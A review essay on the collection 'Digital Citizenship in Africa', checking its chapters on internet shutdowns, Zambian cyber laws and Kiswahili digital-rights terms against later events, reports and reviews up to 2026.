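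The ECOWAS court ruled on 14 July 2022 that Nigeria's Twitter ban was unlawful, and ordered the government to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs and change its laws to protect their rights. Twitter had been back for six months by then, so the judgment could only discourage another ban. Anthonio and Roberts report this ruling, but an earlier passage in their chapter still describes the case as pending.

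Such rulings may not discourage governments much. In June 2020 the same court had found that Togo acted illegally in cutting the internet during protests in 2017, and told the government not to do it again. But according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Access Now's annual report (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the authorities there blocked Facebook, Telegram, Signal and YouTube during protests in 2025, in some cases for up to three months. They also throttled the internet from 9 am to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September.

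National courts have sometimes acted during a shutdown. In Sudan in November 2021, a judge ordered telecoms companies to restore access. They failed to comply, and the internet came back only after the judge issued arrest warrants for their chief executives.

### Are shutdowns ever proportionate?

Anthonio and Roberts argue that internet shutdowns are never justified. Under international human rights law, a government may restrict speech only if the restriction is provided for by law, necessary for a legitimate aim, and proportionate, meaning that it is the least intrusive measure that would work. They argue that a shutdown fails this test because it takes away the rights of every citizen, not just those of people suspected of serious crimes. They also quote a 2015 declaration by international experts on free expression that communications "kill switches" can never be justified.

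This argument is convincing for a national blackout. A government that fears false rumours about an election can publish corrections or prosecute fraud without stopping the whole country's payments. The argument is less convincing for the narrower measures that Anthonio and Roberts also count as shutdowns, since blocking one app in one district for a few hours does not silence all citizens. Ethiopia's shutdown after Hachalu's murder covered the whole country and was surely too broad, but that is an objection to its scope. Access Now's 2025 list even includes Lithuania's block on two Russian social networks under European Union sanctions. That block may be objectionable for other reasons, but it did not cut off a population.

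The ECOWAS court considered Togo's national security defence and found it unpersuasive, so it did not need such a sweeping rule either. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) objects specifically to "blanket" shutdowns, which is an easier position to defend.

The chapter also claims that shutdowns "are designed to constrain digital citizenship", but governments impose some of them to stop cheating in exams. Rosson and Anthonio counted 11 of these in 2025, in Algeria, Iraq, Jordan, Kenya, Sudan and Syria. An exam could serve as a pretext, but Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps every exam season, whether or not anyone is protesting. These governments show little regard for people's rights, and the blocks interrupt political speech, but that is not evidence that they intend to stop it.

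The claim is much better supported for shutdowns during elections and protests. According to Access Now, 14 of the 30 African shutdowns in 2025 came during protests or political instability and eight during elections, with some in both groups.

### More targeted, but not instead of blackouts

Anthonio and Roberts predicted that governments would turn to narrower shutdowns, because national ones cost more as business moves online. Worldwide, platform blocks have indeed increased faster than shutdowns overall. Rosson and Anthonio counted 58 blocks in 2023 and 94 in 2025, a rise of 62 per cent. Over the same period, shutdowns of all kinds rose by 8 per cent, from 289 to a record 313.

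Africa had 30 internet shutdowns in 2025. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns at Record High in Africa as Access 'Weaponised'* (2025) reports 21 for the year before. Access Now's regional total leaves out North Africa and Sudan, which the book's table includes. Adding Algeria, Libya and Sudan brings the 2025 total to about 35, compared with an average of 20 a year in the book's period. Better monitoring may explain some of the increase. Ethiopia had two shutdowns in 2025 and Tanzania had eight, though the book's table lists only one for Tanzania.

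But governments still shut down the internet during elections. Tanzania shut it down nationwide for five days around its vote on 29 October 2025, while security forces killed protesters. Uganda blocked it in January 2026. Its regulator had promised not to, according to the Internet Society's *Internet services blocked in Uganda January 2026* (2026), but on 13 January, two days before the vote, it ordered providers to block access and threatened them with fines and suspended licences.

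Museveni won a seventh term in Uganda's January 2026 election. Internet access returned late on 17 January, but WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X stayed blocked. OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) confirmed the block with tests that volunteers run on their own connections. TRT Afrika's *Uganda says internet fully restored countrywide after January 15 elections* (2026) reports that the regulator later announced a full restoration.

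Anthonio and Roberts did not foresee a selective blackout like the one in 2026. The regulator exempted certain healthcare, banking and government systems and switched off everything else. OONI interprets this as an attempt to get the political benefit of a shutdown while limiting the damage. The exemptions fit that interpretation, although the central bank also reportedly ordered the two big phone companies to suspend mobile money.

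The government also blocked the usual ways around an internet blackout. The satellite company Starlink had disabled its service in Uganda on 1 January at the regulator's request. Nanfuka (2026) explains in *Navigating The Aftermath of Uganda's Internet Shutdown* that the shutdown order stopped the sale of new SIM cards and blocked data roaming to neighbouring networks. Other governments also shut down satellite internet. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 such shutdowns worldwide in 2025, up from four in 2024.

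Human rights lawyers have sued the regulator and the phone companies MTN and Airtel in Kampala's High Court, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?*. A judgment may take a long time. A Ugandan group, Unwanted Witness, brought a similar case over the 2016 election blocks, and it still had no judgment when Anthonio and Roberts were writing, after the 2021 election.

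### Zambia and the politics of speed

Phiri, Abraham and Bosch describe Zambia's online politics as a race between young citizens and the state. They take the term "dromology", the study of speed in politics, from the French theorist Paul Virilio. In a "dromocracy", power goes to whoever moves fastest. Young Zambians gain a short lead when they adopt a new technology and use it to make demands. The state, which has more money, police and legal power, then catches up. They follow this contest over technologies, tactics and laws through three cases.

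In Zambia, a young computer expert replaced President Frederick Chiluba's portrait on the State House website with a cartoon. Police arrested him but had to let him go because no suitable law existed. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse and Crimes Act of 2004, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. *Digital Citizenship in Africa* also dates the hack to 2004, but Chiluba left office in January 2002, so the hack probably happened more than two years before the law was passed.

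In the second case, Zambians used Facebook and text messages to follow the results of the 2015 presidential by-election and the 2016 general election and to check the official count. The chapter describes no attempt by the state to counter this, so the case also fits the theory poorly.

In Zambia, young activists and musicians planned a march in Lusaka against corruption and unemployment. Police banned it, citing Covid rules, and a ruling-party member of parliament urged officers to break the marchers' bones. On 22 June 2020, while riot police patrolled the capital, thirteen activists held a "bush protest", broadcasting their speeches live from an undisclosed place in the bush. More than half a million people watched.

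The government soon revived youth schemes worth $23 million, but voters removed President Edgar Lungu in August 2021. Mumbi Namwawa, a student activist interviewed for the book, thinks the youth movement contributed by getting young people to register and vote. It may have, but "Digital Citizenship in Africa" gives no evidence of how the protest's viewers voted, and Zambia's heavy debt may also have turned voters against Lungu.

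Dromology describes the bush protest well but explains little else. The chapter gives no way to measure speed and doesn't identify a winner of the race. In its own account, force matters at least as much as speed. In March 2020 Zambian police traced and arrested a 15-year-old boy for insulting President Lungu on Facebook. A year later parliament passed the Cyber Security and Cyber Crimes Act, which let the state intercept messages when it believed someone was planning a cybercrime and made internet companies pay for the equipment. On polling day in 2021 the government blocked Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, until the High Court ordered it to restore them.

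### Zambia's cyber laws since 2021

Civil society groups challenged the 2021 Act within weeks. Phiri, Abraham and Bosch write that the case went to the constitutional court, but Malakata's *Civil society wants courts to annul latest cyber legislation* (2021) reports that it went to the Lusaka High Court. The new government of Hakainde Hichilema promised to amend the Act. This led to two laws in 2025, the Cyber Security Act and the Cyber Crimes Act, according to Global Network Initiative's *Scrutinizing Zambia's New Cyber Law Regime in the Shadow of RightsCon*.

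The new laws changed less than promised. The Cyber Security Act bars prosecutors from using evidence from unlawful interception. But it keeps the monitoring centre that the 2021 Act created, and all lawful interception goes through it, according to Mukena (2026), a fellow at the Global Network Initiative. CIPESA (2025), an African internet policy organisation, points out that providers must install systems that can intercept messages in real time, and that judges have too little oversight.

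Some critics accept that Zambia needs laws of this kind. Richard Mulonga, head of Bloggers of Zambia, which had joined the 2021 petition, told the German broadcaster DW that identity theft and online fraud were rampant, but he objected to particular provisions that could restrict free expression and assembly. The Law Association of Zambia sued the government over the cyber-crime laws on 11 July 2025 (Mulenga, *Zambian govt sued over cyber-crime laws*, 2025). Lawyers were still contesting the laws at the High Court in April 2026, four months before the next general election (CPJ, *Zambian lawyers fight for media freedom as journalists harassed ahead of election*, 2026).

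Hichilema came to power with the help of young people who had organised online against Lungu. His government then replaced Lungu's cyber law but kept the means of intercepting communications, much as Abiy rewrote Ethiopia's laws but kept the power to shut down the internet. A simpler explanation than a race between fast citizens and a slow state is that politicians who object to these powers in opposition find them useful in office, and it fits both cases better.

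## Language, gaps in coverage and the reviews

Many African governments write their laws in English, French or Portuguese, and people can hardly object to a law on intercepting messages if they cannot read it. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer and researcher, takes up this problem in the book's last chapter, arguing that debates on digital rights are mostly held in colonial languages, which shuts out people who mainly speak African ones.

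### Why a missing word might matter

For Nyabola, a digital citizen is someone who is present in online public life and can contribute to it meaningfully. A phone and a connection are not enough for that if the discussion is in a language the person barely speaks. The five A's of access don't list language separately, though "ability" could cover it.

Nyabola draws on the Kenyan novelist Ngugi wa Thiong'o's idea that a language carries its speakers' history and culture, so colonial governments that imposed their own languages also gained control over how people saw themselves. English is still the default language of technology in Kenya, and few apps anywhere are designed first for speakers of African languages.

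She then argues that people who have no word for a harm will find it hard to claim a right to protection from it. Her example is Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, which restricts what companies and the state may do with personal information. The government had not translated it into Kiswahili, one of Kenya's two official languages, and Nyabola writes that until 2021 nobody had tried to supply a Kiswahili term for "data protection".

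She blames the market as well as the state. Technology companies deal with "users" rather than citizens and see little profit in people who don't speak English, so the case for including them is civic rather than commercial. This is probably truer of small languages than of Kiswahili. Kenyan phone companies, presumably because they wanted everyone's business, let customers choose English or Kiswahili on their SIM cards, which also sets the language for mobile money.

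Nyabola's chapter is an essay, with no survey or interviews. One of its few figures is that 67 per cent of tweets defending the Ugandan politician Bobi Wine came from Kenya. This shows that political arguments cross borders, but not which language people used. She also overstates the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by reading it as letting people take part in court in their chosen language. The covenant guarantees a free interpreter to defendants who can't follow the court's language, which still supports her basic point that people cannot defend themselves in words they don't understand.

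### Fifty-two terms

Nyabola encountered this problem as a campaigner when Kenya's government began registering people for a digital identity number, the Huduma Namba, in 2019. She and other activists kept having to use the English words "privacy" and "surveillance" when explaining the risks in Kiswahili. She told Padejski in an interview in *Breaking the Language Barrier on Digital Rights in Africa* that the same advocates were always talking to one another and their circle wasn't growing.

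In *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, Nyabola (2024) describes how she used a grant from Stanford University to gather Kiswahili experts from Kenya and Tanzania online to work through a list of 52 terms and definitions. Speakers of Sheng', Kenya's mixed urban slang, also took part. According to The Index Project, the experts translated some terms one to one and others by concept. *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali* (Chimerah, Juma and colleagues, 2023) gives the results with definitions in both languages.

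| English | Kiswahili | How the experts made it |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | *ulinzi data* | "protection" plus the loanword "data" |
| Data privacy | *faragha data* | "privacy" plus "data" |
| Surveillance | *udukizi* | an existing word for eavesdropping |
| Civic space | *uwandaraia* | "open ground" plus "citizen" |
| Artificial intelligence | *akili unde* | "intelligence" plus "constructed" |
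| Deepfake | *ughushi mbizi* | "forgery" plus "diving" |
| Algorithm | *alogaridhimu* | the English word, respelled |

Some of these choices are political. The lexicon defines *udukizi* as a kind of *ufuatiliaji*, an ordinary word for monitoring that it could have used instead. *Udukizi* means eavesdropping, so it sounds more like an accusation, which suits a campaigner better than someone drafting a law. The list is also not fully consistent, since it uses one noun for encryption and another for end-to-end encryption.

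Nyabola's project offered the terms as a free download, printed them on playing cards and wrote a teaching manual. Fifty-four teachers came to workshops in Kenya, but the project couldn't afford any in Tanzania. She reports that the teachers were keen, but doesn't say whether they or their pupils now use the terms. She also wrote a Kiswahili article on data privacy for *Taifa Leo*, Kenya's main Kiswahili newspaper. The paper published it and then stopped communicating with her, although she had offered to write for free. She doesn't know why. More vocabulary will not help much if newspapers won't publish articles that use it.

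### Would ordinary or borrowed words do?

In their introduction, Roberts and Bosch summarise the chapter as showing that there are "no words" for data protection or surveillance, which makes it "practically impossible" for millions of people to claim these rights in their own language. Nyabola makes the weaker claim, in The Nation's *What Will Be the Language of Our Digital Future?*, that Kiswahili has no standardised term for data protection.

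The weaker version is easier to believe, because Kiswahili speakers already had words for privacy and data protection. In October 2022 the Tanzanian digital rights advocate Carol Ndosi asked her Twitter followers what a privacy law should contain. Her post glossed "Right to Privacy" as *haki ya faragha* and "Data Protection" as *ulinzi wa taarifa*, as Global Voices reported. CIPIT's *Mwongozo Wa Ulinzi Wa Data Kwa Biashara Ndogo Na Za Kati* (2023), a guide to the Kenyan Act from a Nairobi research centre, uses *ulinzi wa data*. It covers the duties of small businesses, so it is less useful to a citizen with a complaint.

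Loanwords aren't necessarily an obstacle either. English took "data" from Latin and "surveillance" from French, and the Kiswahili lexicon keeps "data". People can understand a borrowed word once they have heard it explained a few times. An invented word like *uwandaraia* needs explaining too, though a Kiswahili speaker can at least guess its meaning from its parts.

A study of Kenyan patients by Odhiambo and Mars (2018) suggests that translation doesn't guarantee understanding. Nyabola cites it as evidence that patients couldn't give informed consent to telemedicine because technical terms hadn't been translated. Its title, however, suggests that the study tested terms researchers had already translated into Kiswahili. A writer in The Linguist met a similar problem when interviewing Kenyans about their healthcare rights. The Kiswahili for "human rights" was straightforward, but some interviewees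 heard "should" as "compel".

### What Tanzania's law adds

Tanzania has since supplied an official term in the title of its data protection law, *Sheria ya Ulinzi wa Taarifa Binafsi* (law on the protection of personal information), which parliament passed in November 2022. When the law took effect on 1 May 2023, the text was available only in Kiswahili, according to Data Protection Africa's *Tanzania*. The official English version followed six weeks later, on 13 June, in the Government of Tanzania's *Interpretation of Laws (Official English Versions of the Laws Enacted in Kiswahili)* (2023). Nyabola's 2024 article says that Tanzania has no data protection law, which was already out of date when the article appeared.

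Kenya's Act still had no official Kiswahili version when she wrote that article. So Kiswahili has at least three phrases for data protection: the Tanzanian one, CIPIT's and the lexicon's. Anyone who knows one will probably understand the others, but Kiswahili still lacks the standard term that Nyabola wanted.

The two countries also allow a rough test of her larger argument. Tanzania has used Kiswahili in government for decades and has a university institute that keeps its technical vocabulary up to date. If language were the main obstacle to digital rights, Tanzanians should be ahead. Yet Nyabola herself says that the law developed further in Kenya, partly because campaigners there kept going to court. The Nubian Rights Forum and its partners challenged the Huduma Namba in 2019, and Kenya passed its Act that November. (The chapter says the Act followed a ruling that the scheme was unconstitutional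 without one, but the High Court gave its final judgment in January 2020.)

In Tanzania too, the human rights advocate Tito Magoti went to court to challenge thirteen sections of the new law. In May 2024 the High Court ordered the government to amend some of them, as Biometric Update's *Court orders changes to Tanzania's data protection law* reported. But Magoti is a professional, like the Kenyan litigants, and could probably have worked in either language.

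Kenyan organisations won a law despite a shortage of Kiswahili terms, and Tanzania's government has shut down the internet even though plenty of terms exist there. Language probably has more effect on how many people join a campaign than on whether a few determined lawyers can win a case. That effect still matters, and it fits Nyabola's complaint that the same few advocates were doing all the work.

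### Which language, and how many speakers?

Nyabola acknowledges that Kiswahili has a troubled history. It spread inland partly through trade, including the slave trade, and colonial governments then promoted it for their own convenience. Many Ugandans associate it with the 1979 war against Tanzania. She warns that favouring it could push aside smaller languages. In her 2024 article, she also cites critics who doubt that any one language can serve such a diverse continent and who point to the imposition of Amharic on other peoples in Ethiopia.

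She suggests that in Kenya, Sheng' may suit digital citizens better than standard Kiswahili because young people speak it. But Sheng' has no standard form and changes constantly, so a lexicon would date quickly. The project compromised by looking for existing Sheng' terms and trying to avoid complicated ones, though many teenagers seem unlikely to say *mtambowavu* for "bot".

The introduction says that Kiswahili has 82 million speakers but cites no source. The number doesn't appear in Nyabola's chapter, which says only that Kenya and Tanzania have a combined population of over 100 million. Elsewhere she puts the number of speakers at 140 million, and CIO Africa gives more than 200 million. Estimates vary with how well people must speak Kiswahili as a second language to be counted. Any of these figures is large enough for her argument, but she needs an estimate of how many Kiswahili speakers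 can't follow a debate in English, and none of them measures that.

### What the reviewers said

The book seems to have had few reviews. Ataguba (2025) wrote the most substantial one, *Tanja Bosch and Tony Roberts, eds. Digital Citizenship in Africa*, for *African Studies Review*. Ataguba praises the choice of cases from West, East and Southern Africa, calls the long view of Ethiopia inspiring, and finds the writing accessible to readers who know little about the continent. The review covers every chapter except the one on Zambia.

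Ataguba, Bosch and Nyamnjoh all work at the University of Cape Town, and the review also praises Nyamnjoh's foreword. Readers may therefore want to give more weight to the review's criticisms, though the shared affiliation is no reason to dismiss its praise.

Ataguba thinks the book concentrates too much on social media, says too little about African-made artificial intelligence, and should have paid more attention to rural and marginalised communities. In their introduction, the editors had already called the book "guilty of an overemphasis of social media" and asked future researchers to look at radio, participatory video and civic technology (digital tools built for public participation).

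The criticism about rural coverage is fair, and it is connected to the first criticism. Several chapters acknowledge that many people are offline, and Elias and Roberts calculate that only about 30 per cent of Namibians could take part online. But none of the seven case chapters is mainly about rural people. Researchers who start from a hashtag will mostly find Twitter users, while starting from radio might have led them to people without a data connection.

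The point about artificial intelligence is a weaker criticism of this book, since most of the campaigns it studies took place before 2022 and relied on ordinary phones and social media. Ataguba mainly suggests AI as a topic for later volumes, and recommends a 2023 collection by Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye that applies the African philosophy of Ubuntu to AI policy.

Simon Cocking's review for Irish Tech News is short and friendly. He had worked in Namibia in the late 1990s and writes mostly about the Namibia chapter, noting that politicians can also use the tools that expose corruption to hide it. He finds the book "interesting and thought provoking" but doesn't assess its methods or evidence. Much of the page reprints the publisher's description.

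### What the publisher promised

The publisher's description is a poor guide to the contents. It says that the book documents "AI-enabled surveillance", covert disinformation and internet shutdowns in ten countries. Nigeria, Ethiopia, Zambia and Namibia each have at least one chapter to themselves. Uganda, covered in the shutdowns chapter, and Kenya and Tanzania, covered in Nyabola's, bring the total to seven. The shutdowns table covers 36 countries, but mostly as numbers.

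Artificial intelligence is a minor topic in the book. The library record lists "AI" as a keyword, but the index has no entry for it. Anthonio and Roberts discuss automated filtering, with Tanzania as their example. Nyabola uses AI to explain why software can't handle Sheng', calling AI "inherently static and conservative" because it relies on existing data. That is too strong, since developers can retrain a system on newer text. A shortage of training text is a more practical obstacle. Even Kiswahili has little digitised text and speech, according to CIO Africa.

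The book has no concluding chapter, although the description also says that it concludes with recommendations for curbing government and corporate power. The editors' general recommendations take up about a page of the introduction, and individual chapters add their own.

### Nigeria's 95 per cent

The introduction's figure for Nigerians online came from the data company Statista and conflicts with the next chapter's figure of 136 million users. Even 136 million may overstate the number of people online, because Nigeria's telecoms regulator counts active subscriptions and many Nigerians have more than one SIM card. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has put the share of Nigerians online below 60 per cent for both 2020 and 2021.

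The error doesn't affect Ojebode and colleagues' hashtag counts, but it does weaken the editors' comparison between well-connected African countries and the rest.

### What the later volumes cover

The editors acknowledge that English-speaking countries predominate in the book and promise more French- and Portuguese-speaking ones later in the series. They also name two follow-up volumes, *Digital Disinformation in Africa* and *Digital Surveillance in Africa*, to examine these methods of repression in more depth. The publisher's description of the first book suits the three volumes together better than the first alone.

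The later collection on feminist campaigns, by Bosch and Roberts, broadens the series by giving a whole volume to a subject that had one chapter in 2023. It also includes Senegal, where the official language is French, and Mozambique, where it is Portuguese. Radio and participatory video still have no volume of their own. Nor does what the editors call "algorithmic citizenship", in which governments use data from phones and social media to decide who gets welfare payments and public services. That may be the most serious omission, because it could affect people who have never posted anything political.
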